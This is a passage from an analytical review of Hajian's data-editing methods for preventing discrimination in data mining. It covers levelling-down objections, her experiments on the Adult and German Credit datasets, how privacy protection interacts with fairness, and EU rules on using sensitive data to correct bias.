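Method 2 narrows the gap between women and men without improving any woman's record. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. A standard objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is all that matters in distributing goods, is that strict egalitarians would have to welcome levelling down. Most egalitarians avoid the objection by also caring how well off people are.

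Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to software. They imagine a cancer screening program that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers could close the gap by making the program miss more cancers in white patients, which would help no Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down, besides doing needless harm, can deepen stigma, since it suggests that those in charge would rather withdraw a benefit than share it. One of their legal examples is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

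They also found levelling down in common fairness software. When they ran Kamiran and Calders's reweighting technique, the women's results improved and the men's got worse. Method 2 only levels down, since every edit it makes changes a decision for someone in the better-off group to a refusal. In the internet provider's table, it would relabel harmless subscribers who are not black as intruders, which would spread false suspicion more evenly without clearing anyone.

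The veterinarians' rule could also pass without levelling down. Changing four of the women's refusals to approvals in the bank's records would leave the women with 16 refusals among 34 and all veterinarians with 35 among 81, giving an elift of 1.09. This takes one fewer edit than Method 2.

Hajian and colleagues considered changing women's refusals to approvals but set the idea aside because it also changes the overall refusal rate, on the other side of the inequality. However, the women's refusal rate falls by a larger proportion, so this change always lowers elift as long as the bank has also refused some men. Hajian later lists it as an option for slift and the odds ratio, but not for elift, the measure on which she bases her procedures.

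A better argument for her choice is that approving the four women lowers the overall refusal rate, which makes the refusal rates of other protected groups look higher by comparison. If none of the four is young, elift for the young veterinarians rises from 1.04 to 1.16. An owner would have to check for this, just as an owner using Method 2 has to check whether the newly refused men are young.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for instance to remove an unearned advantage or when a good is scarce. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses made unavoidable by limited resources from those caused only by how a fairness rule is enforced. A bank that can afford only 42 loans to veterinarians must refuse some men to approve more women. It could approve two of the refused women in place of two approved men, which would bring elift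 just under 1.1. Method 2 refuses five men and gives none of their loans to women, so scarcity does not justify it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum share of approvals, so that worsening one group's results brings no gain in fairness. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, includes this "levelling up" as an option. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality between groups with a baseline for each group, which also makes levelling down impossible.

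Without such a safeguard, the problem can arise in systems already in use. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system Meta introduced under a legal settlement. The system reduced the disparities the settlement measured but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

### Training records and real decisions

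Method 2 edits training records, not real decisions. No man has to return his loan, and approving four women in the table would not have given them loans either. This is a good defense of the method if nobody uses the table to make decisions, but the method is meant to prepare data for programs that do.

Take a very simple program that gives each new veterinarian the decision that was more common for veterinarians of the same sex:

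| Training table | Women refused | Men refused | Decision for new women | Decision for new men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 40.4% | refuse | approve |
| Method 1 | 52.6% | 44.2% | refuse | approve |
| Method 2 | 58.8% | 51.1% | refuse | refuse |
| Four women approved | 47.1% | 40.4% | approve | approve |

The table passes the test after Method 1, but the program discriminates exactly as before. After Method 2, the program refuses everyone, so it treats the sexes equally.

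The example exaggerates the effect of a few edits because the refusal rates are all close to 50%. The edits would change a program's decisions less if it also considered income and credit history, and a bank could adjust its cut-off for approval. Still, added refusals in the training data tend to make a program refuse more people, and these can include women. If the bank deletes the Sex column before training, the simple program treats all veterinarians as one group. It would approve all of them if trained on the original table, where the refusal rate is 48.1%, and refuse all of them if trained on the table after Method 2, which raises the rate to 54.3%.

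## What the experiments found and how the method was extended

Hajian tested the methodology on two public datasets, Adult and German Credit. Adult consists of census records that researchers use to test how well a program predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hajian used 32,561 of these records and treated women and people aged 30 or under as the protected groups. In German Credit, the file on 1,000 bank customers from the Spanish paper, the protected groups were again foreign workers, women who were not single and people over 50.

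The mining program kept only rules with a confidence of at least 10% and a support of at least 2% of the records in Adult or 5% in German Credit. This gave 5,092 rules in Adult and 32,340 in German Credit. The support limit strongly affects how much discrimination the program can find. In Adult, 2% of the records is about 650 people, so the tests ignored rules about smaller groups. At a threshold of α = 1.2, Hajian counted 274 discriminatory rules in Adult. The count fell to 46 when she raised the support limit to 5%, and to 27 when she raised it to 10%.

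### How much discrimination the edits removed

Hajian's main measure is the drop in the number of discriminatory rules. With MR for the discriminatory rules in the original table and MR′ for those in the edited one, and bars for "the number of":

prevention degree = (|MR| − |MR′|) / |MR|

When the first measure is 100%, the edited table contains no discriminatory rules, not even new ones. The second measure, protection preservation, is the share of acceptable rules that remain acceptable after the edits. Hajian also uses both measures for redlining rules.

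Hajian takes two measures of damage, both ideally zero, from research on hiding rules. *Misses cost* is the share of the original rules that a program can no longer find in the edited table. *Ghost cost* is the share of the edited table's rules that did not exist in the original.

At α = 1.2, German Credit had 991 directly discriminatory rules. Both methods of direct rule protection removed all of them, as well as Adult's 274, and no acceptable rule became discriminatory. The edits therefore did not interfere with one another here, as they did in the example of the female and young veterinarians. The costs differed considerably:

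| Change to the table | Adult: misses | Adult: ghosts | German Credit: misses | German Credit: ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete protected attributes | 66.08% | 0% | 64.35% | 0% |
| Method 1 (change group membership) | 4.16% | 4.13% | 15.44% | 13.52% |
| Method 2 (change decisions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.06% |
| Method 1 with rule generalization | 4.1% | 4.1% | 13.34% | 12.01% |
| Method 2 with rule generalization | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 4.06% |

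Hajian concludes from the first row that deleting the protected attributes does far more damage than editing a few records. But the 66% is the share of Adult's rules that include sex or age. Deleting those columns removes those rules and leaves every other rule unchanged. Someone who deletes the Sex column wants to remove rules about sex, so counting them as losses is a poor measure of how useful the remaining data are.

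Method 2's perfect score for misses is not much of an achievement either. Hajian's procedures consider only rules that end in the unfavourable decision. Since Method 2 only adds unfavourable decisions, it can't lower the confidence of these rules, so none can drop off the list, whichever records the program picks. Rules that predict approval can weaken or disappear, but the measure doesn't count them.

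The ghost cost is more informative. In the German Credit dataset, 4.06% of the rules after Method 2 were new. That is roughly 1,370 rules, each linking some set of traits with a bad outcome, and a program trained on the edited table could use them to turn people down.

Raising the threshold α from 1.2 to 1.7 cut the number of discriminatory rules in the German Credit dataset from 991 to 30, so Method 1 had far less to repair and did less damage to the data. Changing the records with the lowest impact first also reduced the damage noticeably, but it made the program much slower.

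### Redlining and the incomplete cases

For the tests of indirect discrimination, Hajian took the background knowledge from the datasets themselves. This yielded 2,089 correlations from Adult and 22,763 from German Credit. The German Credit total is far more than the Pisa group expects a real analyst to have.

At α = 1.1, Adult had 21 redlining rules, which implied 30 indirectly discriminatory ones. In German Credit, where Hajian now treated only foreign workers as a protected group, no redlining rules appeared at that threshold, so she lowered α to 1 and obtained 37, which implied 42 discriminatory rules. Both methods removed all of the redlining rules. Method 1 lost 0.54% of the rules in Adult and 1.62% in German Credit, while Method 2 again lost none.

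The combined procedure for direct and indirect discrimination uses Method 2 throughout. At α = 1.1, it removed all 280 directly discriminatory rules and all 21 redlining rules from the Adult dataset, with no misses or ghosts. At α = 1, it removed 89.45% of 804 directly discriminatory rules and 41 of 43 redlining rules.

A threshold of 1 is a strange target, because a rule with an elift of exactly 1 counts as discriminatory even though the group fares the same as everyone else. The data pass only if every protected group does better than average. With two protected groups, such as the young and women, these requirements can conflict, because giving older people worse outcomes to help the young also affects older women, and giving men worse outcomes to help women also affects young men. This may be why about 85 rules remained.

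Method 2 with rule generalization also failed to remove every rule in Adult, eliminating 91.58% of the 274 rules at α = 1.2. The remaining rules may not be failures, because a rule with an accepted explanation can still count as discriminatory in the results.

Some of the reported figures are unreliable. Hajian reports that the combined procedure removed 99.97% of 499 rules for German Credit at α = 1, but if one rule remained, the figure would be 99.80%. She also counts 274 directly discriminatory rules in Adult at α = 1.2 in one comparison and 140 in another, although both use the same protected groups and limits on support and confidence. She doesn't explain the difference.

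### What the tests did not measure

The program edits the records until each rule passes, and the tests then count how many rules pass. A high removal rate therefore mainly confirms that the program works as designed. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on the edited records would treat people more equally, or that it would still predict well.

Hajian trained no classifier in these tests and did not use the 16,281 Adult records reserved for testing one. This was a gap even by the standards of the time, because Kamiran and Calders had already compared predictions before and after editing the data. Hajian also does not report how many records each method changed.

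Neither dataset is well suited to the question. Adult records people's incomes rather than decisions made about them. If the unfavourable outcome is an income of $50,000 or less, Method 2 reduces measured discrimination by recording some high earners as low earners. This falsifies a fact, as it does with confirmed attacks in the internet provider's table. Low pay can result from discrimination, but people under 31 also earn less because many have just started their careers, and the rules about them do not separate the two causes.

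German Credit has a similar problem. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the final column records whether the customer complied with the loan contract. All 1,000 customers had received a loan. A rule linking foreign workers with bad credit therefore describes who broke their contracts, not whom the bank turned away.

The correction also shows that one of Hajian's protected groups was mislabeled. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the widely used version of the data has "severe errors" in its coding information. Single men and women who were not single share the same code, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from the data. The group that Hajian protects as "female and not single" therefore includes an unknown number of single men. The same error affects the Pisa group's findings about these women. The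 method's arithmetic would work the same way on any label, but the results are not evidence about discrimination against women.

The way the bank's records were sampled also distorts ratios such as slift and elift. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and whoever drew the sample included far more bad loans than their real share, giving 300 bad and 700 good. Suppose that 6% of one group and 3% of other customers really broke their contracts, so slift is 2. If the sample includes bad loans at ten times the rate of good ones, the figures become 39% and 24%, and slift falls to 1.65. A threshold of 1.2 is therefore more lenient in such a sample than it would be for all the bank's customers. The odds ratio, olift, would not change.

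### Adding privacy protection

Between 2012 and 2015, Hajian and her colleagues extended the work to data that also need privacy protection. A common privacy standard, *k-anonymity*, requires every combination of identifying traits in a table to fit at least k people. With k = 5, someone who knows a neighbour's age, job and sex cannot use them to narrow the search to fewer than five records.

Published rules can also reveal information about individuals, even when each rule covers many people. In one of Hajian's examples, a bank publishes one rule that holds for 41 veterinarians approved for credit and another that holds for the 40 who earn more than €15,000. Subtraction shows that one approved veterinarian earns €15,000 or less, so anyone who can identify that person learns something about their income.

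Anonymizing data changes the counts on which the discrimination measures depend, which complicates applying privacy and discrimination protection one after the other. Hajian shows this with seven credit applicants. The bank refused two of three women and one of four men, so slift is 2.67. Without any change in the bank's decisions, slift drops to 2 if the data owner hides the sex of one refused woman to protect her privacy, and rises to 4 if the owner hides the sex of the approved woman instead.

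Anonymization can also destroy a legitimate explanation. In another example, the bank refused 20 of 34 female veterinarians. Late repayment explains this because the bank also refused 37 of the 64 veterinarians who had paid late, a rate of 57.8%, and the test requires at least 52.9%. But 59 of those 64 earned more than €15,000, so the two counts together reveal a group of only five people. To hide them when k = 8, the procedure adds eight to the count of late payers. This lowers the refusal rate among late payers to 37 of 72 (51.4%), so the explanation no longer passes the test.

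For published rules, Hajian anonymizes first and repairs discrimination second. She proves that this order preserves k-anonymity, because her repairs only increase counts and never narrow the gap between two related counts. When slift is the measure, for example, the program increases the published number of women in the context without increasing the number refused. This resembles Method 1, except that it changes the published counts rather than the underlying records.

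Hajian's experiments confirm that anonymizing data alone has an unpredictable effect on discrimination. In the German Credit dataset, it removed up to 94% of the discriminatory patterns and created none. In the Adult dataset, it removed none, and in some settings 40% of the discriminatory patterns found afterwards were new.

Protecting against both threats distorted the patterns modestly more than anonymization alone. With k = 5 in the Adult dataset, anonymizing changed the counts of 39.5% of the patterns, and adding discrimination protection at α = 1.2 raised this to 42.1%. The average change in a count rose from 0.15% to 1.04%.

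This part of the thesis also reports how accurately a classifier built from the edited patterns predicted the outcomes of new cases:

| Protection | Adult (k = 5, α = 1.2) | German Credit (k = 3, α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| Privacy only | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Discrimination only | 69.1% | 57.2% |
| Both | 72.4% | 58.2% |

Hajian rightly emphasizes that protecting against both threats does little more damage than protecting against one, and in these cases accuracy was even slightly higher with both protections than with discrimination protection alone. But compared with no protection, accuracy in German Credit fell by almost 12 percentage points. Since 700 of the 1,000 customers were good risks, labelling every customer "good" would be right about 70% of the time. The original classifier did no better than this, and the protected ones did considerably worse. With a looser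 threshold the loss was smaller, and in Adult at α = 1.5 discrimination protection alone reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point.

These figures suggest that a strict threshold can make the results considerably less useful, but they don't fill the gap in the earlier tests, because here the program edits published patterns rather than records.

Hajian also considered *differential privacy*, a stricter standard that limits how much one person's presence in the data can affect the results, typically by adding random noise to them. Repairing discrimination after the noise is added does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the repairs do not use the original data again. She expects this version to lose more information, but her experiments with it were only preliminary.

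For owners who want to publish the records themselves, Hajian developed another approach that replaces precise values with broader ones. A program might turn ages 30, 31 and 32 into "30 to 35", or "male" and "female" into "any sex". She chose this approach partly for legal reasons. According to her, some countries, including Sweden, do not accept or do not favour publishing falsified values but allow broader ones. The program extends an existing anonymization algorithm, Incognito, which systematically searches the possible ways of broadening the data. Hajian's version keeps only those that satisfy both k-anonymity and the discrimination threshold.

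On the Adult dataset, the resulting tables were as useful as tables that were only anonymized, or slightly less useful, including for training a decision tree. The search was sometimes faster than plain Incognito because the second test rules out many options early. It became slower when the program had to check combinations of six or eight traits.

However, the approach can amount to deleting a column, the remedy that the methodology set out to improve on. In Hajian's worked example with ten applicants, three ways of broadening sex and race achieve 3-anonymity, and two of them also pass the discrimination test. Both replace every entry for sex with "any sex", which leaves no information in that column. Hajian suggests broadening correlated traits too, for instance by merging neighbouring postcodes, but she only sketches this extension and did not test it.

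### Using sensitive data under EU law

A data owner using the methodology must know who belongs to a protected group, at least while editing the records. This can conflict with data protection law, which restricts the use of special categories of sensitive information. An annotated online edition of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* lists these categories as race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, genetic data, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data that identify someone. Sex and age are not listed, so the owner needs no special permission to use them, though the ordinary rules on personal data still apply. Foreign-worker status is not listed either, but it may reveal someone's ethnic origin.

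The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories of personal data to correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of the Act's non-discrimination rules, describes this permission as an attempt to ease the tension between correcting bias and protecting data. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a company that uses ethnic data to correct bias in recruitment. It concludes that the company can reasonably assume it complies if it meets all the conditions, but not if it then uses the data for anything else.

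The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the permission in July 2026. Its new Article 4a covers providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) of any AI system or model. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of personal data as far as strictly necessary to meet their duties to detect and correct bias. Everyone else it covers may do so where the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but Article 4a does not require them to look for it. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for such use to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

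The organization may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not achieve the same result, and it must record why they would not. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, secure them with measures such as pseudonyms, and keep other parties from receiving or accessing them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

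A bank could therefore use ethnicity to edit its own loan records, but it could not rely on Article 4a to publish the edited table with the ethnicity column included. The same applies to the internet provider that wants to share cleaned intruder reports with other companies.

Method 1 is pointless for ethnicity because it changes only the protected column, which the bank has a duty to delete. Once that column is gone, the table is the same as if no edits had been made. Method 2's edits would remain because they are in the decision column, and so would the extra refusals.
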